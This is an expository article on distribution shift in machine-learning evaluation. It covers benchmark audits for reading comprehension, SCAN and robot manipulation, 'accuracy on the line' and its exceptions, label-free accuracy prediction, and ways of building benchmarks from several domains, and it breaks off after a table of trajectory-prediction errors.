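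The researchers then changed the source of the passages but kept the procedure for writing questions the same. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each source themselves, after practising on 500. Their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, respectively.

This rules out sample overfitting as a major cause, and it makes it hard to blame bad questions for the drops on Reddit and Amazon. But SQuAD's training passages also come from Wikipedia, so the models may have done badly on Reddit because they generalise weakly to kinds of text they hadn't trained on. This experiment can't distinguish this explanation from overfitting to the test distribution.

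### Jump twice

In photographs and ordinary prose, it is hard to say exactly what has changed between two distributions. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, avoided this with SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands. A small grammar generates all of them and fixes the right answer to each. For example, the answer to "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP. The researchers trained recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

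| Test commands | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training had only on its own | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training had only on its own | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was probably easier because its action appeared throughout the training data, for instance in the answer to "walk left". The action for "jump" appeared only with that command on its own. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining combinations to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

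Repeating the random split would not have exposed the problem, because nearly every part of a randomly chosen test command also appears in training commands. Given these results, a score of 99.8% is not enough to conclude that a network has learned the rules of the language. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that one could see the results as trivial confirmation that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answer that the training data contained enough evidence to learn the rules, and that people who had learned them would apply them to a new verb.

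That is less clear for "jump", since nothing in the training set shows that it combines with other words the way "walk" does. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. The failures also depend on the network's design. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a new design that did substantially better than other recurrent networks.

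### Moving the blocks

The most detailed recent evidence comes from robotics. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into a robot's movements. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited the five simulated benchmarks that papers on such policies report most often: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0.

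In CALVIN, a robot arm at a table gets a chain of five instructions, and the score is the average number it completes. In the usual version, policies train on three table scenes and are tested on a fourth. During training the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions.

Jiang and colleagues first redrew the sequences of instructions, using the benchmark's own generator. Then they went back to the official sequences and varied the starting positions of the blocks within the training range:

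| Policy | Official test | New sequences | New block positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New sequences changed the scores by at most 0.11, no more than the noise between runs. With new positions, X-VLA completed one fewer task on average, and the share of chains it finished fell from 71% to 46%. On LIBERO, redrawing the starting states changed the success rates of three other policies by less than one point. So there is little sign of sample overfitting on either benchmark, but the narrow test distribution has a large effect on CALVIN scores.

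Jiang and colleagues note that the later policies lose more in absolute terms. The proportional losses, however, are 25%, 23% and 21%, and there are only three policies, so this is weak evidence that the problem is growing. They could not test more because most teams do not release both the trained policy and the script that produced its score.

### Why the blocks stayed inside the training range

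Earlier audits, such as LIBERO-Pro, also changed the scenes and instructions and found that high scores fell. Jiang and colleagues object that those changes went outside the training distribution, so a drop might only mean that a policy generalises weakly to new conditions. The same ambiguity affects the SQuAD results. In the CALVIN experiment, every new block position could have occurred in training, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the drop shows overfitting.

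That conclusion is a little too strong, because the new positions might just be harder, for instance if some put a block in an awkward spot for the gripper. The policies would then have done better on the official positions because those were easier, not because the policies had fitted them. The rebuilt ImageNet showed that harder test items can cause such a gap, and the block experiment does not rule out this explanation.

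Either way, the official score is a poor guide to performance over the training range. It estimates the average number of tasks a policy completes when the blocks start in one particular arrangement, whereas performance over the training range is the average over all the arrangements. X-VLA completes about 4.17 tasks on average from the official arrangement and about 3.14 over all of them.

The argument about P and Q assumed that the test items come from P. In CALVIN, the test items cover only a narrow part of the block positions found in training. A test this narrow can mislead about performance on the training distribution itself, even without any shift. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained a detector on a whole year's slides but tested it only on slides from one technician. Testing on slides from the whole year would solve this problem without any data from a new hospital.

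SimplerEnv gives a more mixed picture. It simulates a real robot arm, and policies for it normally train on recordings of the real one. In one task, the robot has to stack a green block on a yellow one. Jiang and colleagues reversed the colours in the instruction, started the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table, or randomised the positions of the blocks and the arm. Success rates over 288 trials, to the nearest point, were:

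| Policy | Official setup | Blocks raised | Colours reversed | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 60% | 31% | 53% | 56% |
| Dexbotic | 45% | 27% | 48% | 39% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25% | 21% | 16% | 16% |
| CogACT | 21% | 22% | 10% | 11% |

The two weaker policies had their largest drop in performance when the colours changed, and the two stronger ones had theirs when the blocks were higher up. The single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the stronger policies may act as if every block sits on the table.

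Only six of the twelve changes from the official setup are clearly drops by their 95% confidence intervals, and those intervals are probably too narrow because the 288 official trials use the same 24 starting states twelve times each. How far these conditions are "inside" the training data is also debatable. Of the 53,192 training recordings, 30 ask for yellow on green, but the official instruction, green on yellow, is nearly as rare, with 41 recordings.

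### High scores without the ability

LIBERO has four suites of tasks, and a good score is supposed to require understanding the instructions. To test this, Jiang and colleagues built a model with 0.09 billion parameters, no language encoder and no large-scale training on robot data. LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so the model received a code for each task in place of the text. Its success rates are below, with those of OpenVLA, a widely cited policy with 7 billion parameters:

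| Suite | Small model, best version | Small model, final version | OpenVLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

Of several versions of the small model saved during training, the one that scored highest on the test comes within one point of the best result on three of the four suites. LIBERO's rules allow choosing a version by its test score because there is no separate validation set, but this risks sample overfitting. The final version, which is not chosen this way, comes within one point on only one suite, though it still beats OpenVLA on all four.

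A high score on LIBERO is not evidence that a policy understands instructions, because a model that never receives the text can score about as well. A high-scoring policy may well understand them, but the score doesn't show it. Even so, LIBERO is still heavily used. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) gives scores between 96.5% and 98.1% for six policies.

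With scores this close, it is also hard to tell which policy is better. Jiang and colleagues used only the published averages to check claims of beating the previous best result. They could establish statistical significance for 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but the averages alone are not enough to show it.

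Another weakness of SimplerEnv is that it does not restrict where training data comes from. X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, reportedly succeeded in 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues trained four policies of 22 million parameters, one for each task, on 120 scripted demonstrations apiece, recorded in the simulator with objects within 2.5 millimetres and 15 degrees of their official starting positions. The four policies together succeeded in 91 trials.

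The authors adjusted how they generated the demonstrations until the policies scored well, so 91 shows what score is reachable this way but is not a fair estimate of how good such policies usually are. When they trained a small model on the standard recordings of the real robot instead, it scored 0%. A high score on SimplerEnv could therefore mean that a policy generalises from real recordings to the simulator, or that its builders collected training data very similar to the test data.

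The small model without a language encoder did much worse on the two benchmarks with the fewest problems. It trailed the best reported result by about 35 points on RoboTwin 2.0 and by 60 on RoboCasa. Jiang and colleagues note that objects and scenes vary much more in RoboTwin 2.0 than in LIBERO and CALVIN. They recommend using this kind of variety to make benchmarks difficult, rather than differences between the training data and the test, because anyone who can choose the training data can remove those differences.

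## Does the ordinary score predict performance elsewhere?

A score on P is often a good guide to Q, though it can mislead. On the rebuilt ImageNet, every model lost accuracy but the ranking hardly changed. If models that do better on P nearly always do better on Q too, a hospital that only wants the best detector can choose it from a test on P, and testing on further distributions is mostly wasted effort. A lot of evidence supports this objection.

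### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues collected much of that evidence in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They tested more than 3,000 models on both P and Q and plotted each model's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q. For many pairs of distributions, the points fell close to a straight line.

The line is straightest after a probit transform, which stretches both axes. The transform, written Φ⁻¹, turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. Going from 97.7% to 99.9% therefore counts for as much as going from 84.1% to 97.7%. Accuracy is "on the line" if

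Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + intercept

with the same slope and intercept for every model. R² measures how well the line fits. It is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy on Q that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| P | Q | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuild of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
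| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from some cameras | Photos from other cameras (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos from some cameras | Photos from other cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of these fits are very close. The CIFAR-10 models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar training images, to modern networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it only 1% of the training set moved it along the line but rarely off it.

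### Why there would be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line follows from geometry. The inputs for each of two classes form a round cloud of points in d-dimensional space, with centres at μ and −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier uses a unit vector θ and assigns each input to a class by which side of the midpoint it falls on along θ. Its accuracy on P is Φ(θ·μ/σ).

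The shift to Q multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is a classifier's deviation from that line. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers, this is about 0.018.

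The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the models learned. If someone who knows the models picks Δ, the relationship between the two accuracies can be far from linear. The cows and camels example breaks the independence requirement, because moving the animals to a zoo changes the background, which one of the two rules relies on. The proof gives a reason to expect a linear relationship only when the shift is unrelated to the features that separate good models from bad ones.

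### Exceptions

The clearest exception in the original study is the breast cancer data from five hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on P, accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging each kind of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it. Scores on P would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing among these models.

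Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts. A third exception was a version of the wildlife data with a different split.

Pretraining can also put models on different lines. Pretrained networks followed their own line on the wildlife photos, though on the satellite images they scored higher but stayed on the same line as the others. Networks trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its rebuild than the usual line predicts. When two models lie on different lines, the one that scores lower on P can score higher on Q.

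### Ranking and level

A rising line supports the claim that models keep their ranking on another distribution, but it usually contradicts the claim that they keep the same level of accuracy. People often confuse these two claims.

For example, if the line has a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0 on probit-scaled axes, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on P score 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% on Q. The ranking stays the same, but the best model makes five times as many errors on Q as on P. Estimating the slope requires testing several models on labelled data from Q, because scores on P alone don't determine it.

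Even the ranking of models carries over to Q only approximately. Suppose the transformed accuracies on Q have a standard deviation of 0.5 across models. With an R² of 0.996, models that are about 80% accurate on Q typically lie about 0.9 percentage points off the line, and with an R² of 0.881 they lie about 4.8 points off. Part of that scatter is sampling error, but the rest reflects real differences between models. A fit that looks perfect over a range from 30% to 95% can therefore be a poor guide to which of two leading models, half a point apart, is better on Q.

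### A wider choice of models

A line fitted to the scores of 200 models may not hold for other models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies found few inverse relationships partly because the models they tested were too alike.

They returned to the five-hospital data with ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer, then retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained batches of 24 classifiers at once, penalising any two in a batch that responded to the same features. This pushes some classifiers towards features that ordinary training would neglect.

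For nearly every network, the ordinary classifiers with slightly higher scores on P did worse at the unfamiliar hospital. This pattern is easy to miss because their scores on P spanned a narrow range. It was obvious with the more varied classifiers, where accuracy at the unfamiliar hospital first rose with accuracy on P and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could overlook this. They kept only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with nearly equal scores on P and very different scores on Q. Researchers who keep only the version of each model that does best on P will get a similar strip, so they can't discover that accepting a slightly worse score on P would have given them a better one on Q.

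Inverse relationships also appeared to some extent without the penalty, on four of five further datasets. One of the four was Waterbirds, a semi-artificial version of the cow and camel problem. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird's habitat.

This is good evidence that the line can bend or reverse on data that researchers actually use. It doesn't show that reversal is common, and Teney and colleagues say its frequency is hard to estimate. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because other methods that use extra knowledge about the task beat the paper's best classifiers on both P and Q.

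### Changed labels and changed proportions

Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers tables of records. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each task has a test set from conditions absent from the training data, such as another region or type of insurance. Across these tasks and 19 kinds of model, accuracy on P correlated with accuracy on Q at 0.81.

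That looks like support for the line, but a correlation pooled over tasks can be misleading. Suppose two models score 60% and 62% on P in a hard task, and 55% and 53% on Q. In an easy task, they score 90% and 92% on P, and 85% and 83% on Q. In both tasks, the model that does better on P does worse on Q, yet the pooled correlation is 0.99 because the easy task is easy on both distributions. A hospital therefore can't use the 0.81 to decide how to rank models for its own task. Gardner and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the best validation accuracy on P, which can hide an inverse relationship.

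The best tree-based model's accuracy fell from P to Q by amounts ranging from 1.3 points for predicting income in another region to 34.5 points for predicting whether pupils at another school would answer their next question correctly. The drops were largest where the share of positive cases had changed most. Accuracy on P and the change in that share together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on Q. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the drop and concept shift, a change in the correct answers for given inputs.

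Concept shift can nevertheless do two quite different things to the line. Suppose a new hospital's pathologists give the opposite label to a share c of patches, and these are no harder or easier for the models than other patches. A model with accuracy a on P then has this accuracy on Q:

accuracy on Q = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c = c + (1 − 2c)a

If c is 10%, models that scored 95% and 85% now score 86% and 78%. Their ranking stays the one it was, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.

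In practice, pathologists are more likely to disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a tenth of all patches show only a tiny cluster of stray cells, which the old hospital counts as tumour and the new one does not. Two detectors are each right on 95% of the other patches. The first flags 90% of the tiny clusters and the second flags 40%, so they score 94.5% and 89.5% on P. At the new hospital, the first scores lower than the second, 86.5% against 91.5%, because it learned the old hospital's rule better.

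*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between the two accuracies can be negative even if the labelling rule stays the same. Noisy labels can be enough to cause this when there are also many irrelevant features for a model to learn.

### When a changed test still rewards the shortcut

On many shifted test sets, models' accuracy rises with their accuracy on the ordinary test, which is surprising if spurious correlations are as harmful as people fear. One possible explanation is that these correlations seldom matter in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) gives a different one: most of these tests change something, but don't change the spurious correlation enough for relying on it to hurt a model's accuracy.

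They call such a benchmark misspecified. A split into training and test distributions is well-specified if a model that relies on the spurious correlation is less accurate on the test distribution than one that relies on stable features; a drop in accuracy from training to test is not enough.

In the cow and camel example, the shape rule is right on 90% of photos from any distribution, while the background rule's accuracy equals the share of photos whose background matches the animal, which is 95% on P.

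| Photos in Q with the expected background | Background rule | Shape rule | Does the test expose the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | No, the rules tie |
| 85% | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | Yes |

At 92%, the background rule has lost three points, so a researcher might correctly report that the benchmark contains a real distribution shift and that models do worse under it. But the background rule still scores two points higher than the shape rule, so anyone who develops models to do well on this Q will end up with models that rely on the grass. The shape rule scores higher only if the background rule falls below 90%.

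The rising line follows from the same numbers. If a model follows the background on a share w of photos, chosen at random, and the shape on the rest, its accuracy on P, in percent, is 90 + 5w. If r% of the photos in Q have the expected background, its accuracy on Q is 90 + (r − 90)w. With r = 92, models with a higher w are more accurate on both P and Q, so the line rises. With r = 50, a higher w raises accuracy on P but lowers it on Q, so the line slopes down.

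Salaudeen and colleagues prove conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They show that these conditions eliminate "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between accuracy in and out of distribution. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues also audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that the datasets are misspecified.

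That inference needs care, because the line also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model follows the background on half the photos, and the models differ only in how well they recognise shapes, from 60% to 90%. Their accuracy then ranges from 77.5% to 92.5% on P, and from 55% to 70% at the zoo, where r = 50. The line rises even though the split is well specified, because every model still relies on the shortcut. A rising line is therefore a reason to suspect the test, and a stronger one if the models differ in what they rely on.

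Some datasets do pass. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but this relationship is reversed in the standard test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in the two domains where colour was a good guide and poorly in the reversed one. Adding another domain with reversed colours brought results in the worst domain much closer to the rest. So whether a split is well-specified depends on the training data as much as on the test data.

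Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital that treats patients before the X-ray, but it will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

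A correlation that holds at every hospital isn't spurious in any useful sense if it will last and only average accuracy matters. If farms everywhere have the expected background in 92% of photos, a farmer should choose a model that relies on the background, and an i.i.d. test or a test on typical new farms is enough to assess it. Those tests aren't enough for the collapsed lungs, where the errors fall on one group of patients, or when a correlation that has held so far might break. A well-specified split is a stress test, so its score doesn't estimate accuracy at a typical new site.

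### Finding the images that reverse the line

A test set can also hide a reversal inside an average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for one. It works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on P, up to 4,200 for one dataset.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from P and apply the probit transform.
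3. Record which items from Q each model gets right, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item.
4. Fix the number of items to select, S. Give every item a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between accuracy on P and weighted accuracy on Q as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to S.
5. Take the selected items and compute the correlation again, using models that played no part in the selection.

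The weights are a practical shortcut, since there are far too many possible subsets to try them all.

Terra Incognita is a collection of wildlife photos from camera traps. When models were trained on three locations and tested on a fourth, the correlation across models between the ordinary score and the score at the new location was 0.89 on all 6,122 test images and −0.77 on about 1,000 selected ones. The selected images tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training photos, with animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set of 71,433 and −0.60 on a subset of about 55,000.

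The trend on a whole test set can be the opposite of the trend on three-quarters of it, because a large advantage on a minority of items can outweigh a small disadvantage on the majority. For example, if model B is one point worse than model A on 77% of the X-rays and 15 points better on the other 23%, B is 2.7 points better overall.

The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied greatly in size between datasets. In PACS, where models trained on photos, paintings and cartoons must recognise sketches, it had 250 of 3,929 images. For one hospital in the breast cancer data, it had 60,000 of 146,722 patches.

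### Does the selection manufacture the result?

This method searches thousands of images and might only be collecting the ones that the weaker model alone gets right. For any two models that make different mistakes, the weaker one will score higher on such a collection, so its higher score is not evidence of spurious correlations.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation, so the reversal doesn't come from using fewer items. The items that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the method isn't simply collecting hard images. Most importantly, they selected subsets with one group of models and tested them on another, and a subset that only exploited the quirks of the first group shouldn't reverse the ranking of the second. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had different architectures,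 such as ResNets and vision transformers. Using rank correlation to limit the influence of outliers made little difference.

These checks address the worry fairly well. The reversal is repeatable for these images and for models trained on this P. It is less certain that spurious correlations cause it. Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because a better model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. Vision-language models, which can classify images from a written description without training on P, provide some evidence against this explanation. Their correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, but wrong labels should have penalised the better vision-language models too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that such models are robust, because P and the selected images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or may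 both have been in their training data.

It is also hard to say what the selected items have in common. Among the X-rays, which have patient records, 68% of the subset had a label in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the full set. The share of X-rays with no finding barely changed. Automatically generated descriptions of the subsets in other datasets were inconsistent. A correlation of −0.60 does not measure how large the differences in accuracy are, because it can be the same whether the models differ by one point or by twenty.

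Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of items, but in the conference version they write that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. The overall line in Terra Incognita is real and useful to someone who cares about average accuracy at that camera, but it predicts accuracy poorly for the animals photographed in infrared.

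### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital usually has many slides of its own but few labels for them. If it could predict a detector's accuracy from the unlabelled slides, it could avoid most of the cost of testing on Q.

One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of items from P on which the model exceeds it equals the model's accuracy on P. The share of items from Q on which the model exceeds the same threshold is its predicted accuracy on Q. Another method uses agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so anyone with several models can estimate the line from unlabelled data.

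In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 shifted test sets. They counted a method as effective on a test set if the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models exceeded 0.7.

| Test set | Confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 |
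| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Breast tissue from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Blond men, in a test of hair colour | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Women who are ill, in chest X-rays | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 |

The methods work best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers used most often to test them. A hospital that used the agreement method to choose among detectors for the breast tissue would tend to choose the worse ones.

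In the hair-colour test, most blond people in the training photos are women, so ordinary models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently classify blond men as not blond. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will badly misjudge the models' accuracy on blond men. To check whether spurious correlations were to blame, Yu and colleagues applied five of the methods to the separate object categories in PACS, which have no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, with no sign of the same failure.

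None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift either, since that takes labels from Q.

### When one distribution is enough

A test on P is enough to choose between models if the models learned from similar data, their scores differ widely, and earlier models have stayed on the line under the kind of change in question, as they have with new photos from the same websites. Someone choosing a network for ordinary photographs in 2021 could usually have relied on ImageNet scores.

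The ordinary score doesn't tell users how accurate a model will be on new data, because the two accuracies can differ even when they are linearly related. It is also a weak basis for choosing between models with similar scores or different pretraining, and for any task where a model could plausibly rely on a shortcut that might fail on the new data. Several of these problems have occurred with medical images. A hospital buying a detector may find it easier to test the detector on its own slides than to infer its accuracy from the linear relationship. If the detector is about 80% accurate there, 400 independent labelled patches would measure its accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

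Testing on Q alone can also mislead. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. At many points during training, they predicted accuracy on each of the seven from accuracy on the familiar dataset, and recorded how far the model was above or below the prediction. For some pairs of datasets, a model that was above the prediction on one tended to be above it on the other. For other pairs it tended to be below, and the same pair could show either pattern depending on the model.

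The models, OPT and OLMo 2, are old and fairly small by current standards, and newer ones may behave more consistently. But the differences between datasets were large. The biggest OPT model scored 96.1% on the dataset it had trained on, 86.0% on a second dataset, MNLI, and 49.7% on a third, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. A researcher who hadn't tested it on PAWS would have concluded that it generalises well.

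## How to build a benchmark from several distributions

A model can pass one changed test and fail the next, so a builder has to choose which distributions to include. Koh and colleagues give a simple way to describe the options. Suppose there are D domains, such as hospitals, and domain d has its own distribution P_d. The training distribution P and the test distribution Q are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

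P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w_D P_D

Q = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_D P_D

The weights in each line add up to 1, and any of them can be zero. If three hospitals supply 80%, 15% and 5% of the training patches and a fourth supplies none, then w = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05, 0). A test with v = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) contains patches from only the three training hospitals in new proportions, which is a subpopulation shift. A test with v = (0, 0, 0, 1) shares no hospital with the training data, so it tests domain generalisation.

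Some tests use data from new distributions and also compare accuracy across groups seen in training. One WILDS dataset consists of satellite images labelled by land use. Its test images come from later years than its training images, but from the same regions of the world. Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

The formula treats each P_d as fixed, so a hospital that replaces its scanner counts as two domains, before and after. Whoever builds the benchmark has to decide what counts as a domain, and a change within a domain will not show up in the results.

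### Real sources

The WILDS datasets mostly use domains that exist anyway, and their number varies enormously:

| Data | Domain | Domains | Examples | Examples per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node patches | Hospital | 5 | 455,954 | 91,191 |
| Wildlife photos | Camera | 323 | 203,029 | 629 |
| Product reviews | User | 2,586 | 539,502 | 209 |
| Computer code | Repository | 8,421 | 150,000 | 18 |
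| Molecules | Scaffold | 120,084 | 437,929 | 3.6 |

A scaffold is the core structure that related molecules share. With so many scaffolds, a builder can estimate average performance on new ones quite well, but 3.6 molecules per scaffold are too few to estimate performance on any particular one. Each hospital supplies plenty of patches, but only one hospital is left for the final test, so the test can't show how much hospitals vary.

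Real sources have the advantage that their changes actually happen in practice. But several things change at once, so it is hard to tell whether a detector failed because of the stain, the scanner or the patients. The performance drops in WILDS are also not typical of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts did little harm.

### Each domain in turn

A builder with only a few domains can get more out of them by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each domain. DomainBed, a test suite from 2020, formalised the procedure. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the four image styles in PACS and reports the average of the four scores.

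Four scores are better than one, but they are not independent, because any two of the models share two of their three training domains. Averaging the scores can also hide a failure. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the photos from one domain, 90% from a second and 5% from a third, while the shape rule is right 90% of the time in every domain. A model learns whichever rule, shape or background, is right more often on its pooled training photos.

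| Domain left out | Background rule in training | Rule learned | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% match | 47.5% | Shape | 90% |
| 90% match | 50% | Shape | 90% |
| 5% match | 92.5% | Background | 5% |

The average is 62%, which does not describe any of the three models. Only the last split is well-specified, because the training data in the other two shows that the background is unreliable. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original split for datasets such as ColoredMNIST.

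### Re-splitting one collection

A builder can also split an existing collection so that the training and test sets differ in a chosen way. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) does this with ImageNet. It groups the narrow classes into broad ones, then randomly splits the narrow classes in each group between training and test. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then be tested on Dalmatians. *BREEDS* calls this subpopulation shift, but it is domain generalisation because the test breeds never appear in training.

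The grouping took some manual work. ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings".

The random division is the main strength of this method. Unlike the old and rebuilt versions of ImageNet, the two halves of BREEDS come from one collection, so neither should be harder on average. Chance can still make one half harder, especially in the two tasks with only four narrow classes per group. But accuracy fell by more than 30% for most models, probably because the breeds were unfamiliar.

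A random split doesn't work if the test set is supposed to contain extreme cases. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that predict the movements of cars and other road users, describes re-splitting with two functions. A characterisation function c measures some property of each traffic scene, and a splitting function f uses the result to put the scene in training or test. For the hospital slides, c could measure how purple a patch is and f could hold out the most purple 15%. Replacing c gives a new benchmark without any new data.

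Navarro and colleagues re-split about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data in three ways:

- **Bystanders:** c counts the road users that have no influence on the recorded car, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the most. The researchers also delete these bystanders from the test scenes.
- **Danger:** c scores how much risk the car has to anticipate, and f holds out the top 15%.
- **Roads:** c describes the road layout as a network, and f holds out the groups of layouts that are most distinct from the rest. These are mostly long, straight roads.

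The table shows how the error changes from validation scenes, which resemble the training data, to test scenes. The error is the distance between a road user's true final position and the closest of six predicted ones.

| Model | Random split | Bystanders | Danger | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1% | +12% | +3% | −5% |
| AutoBot | −1% | +27% | +21% | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | +1% | +23% | +8% | +17% |
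| Wayformer | +1% | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| MTR | 0% | +21% | +11% | +8% |

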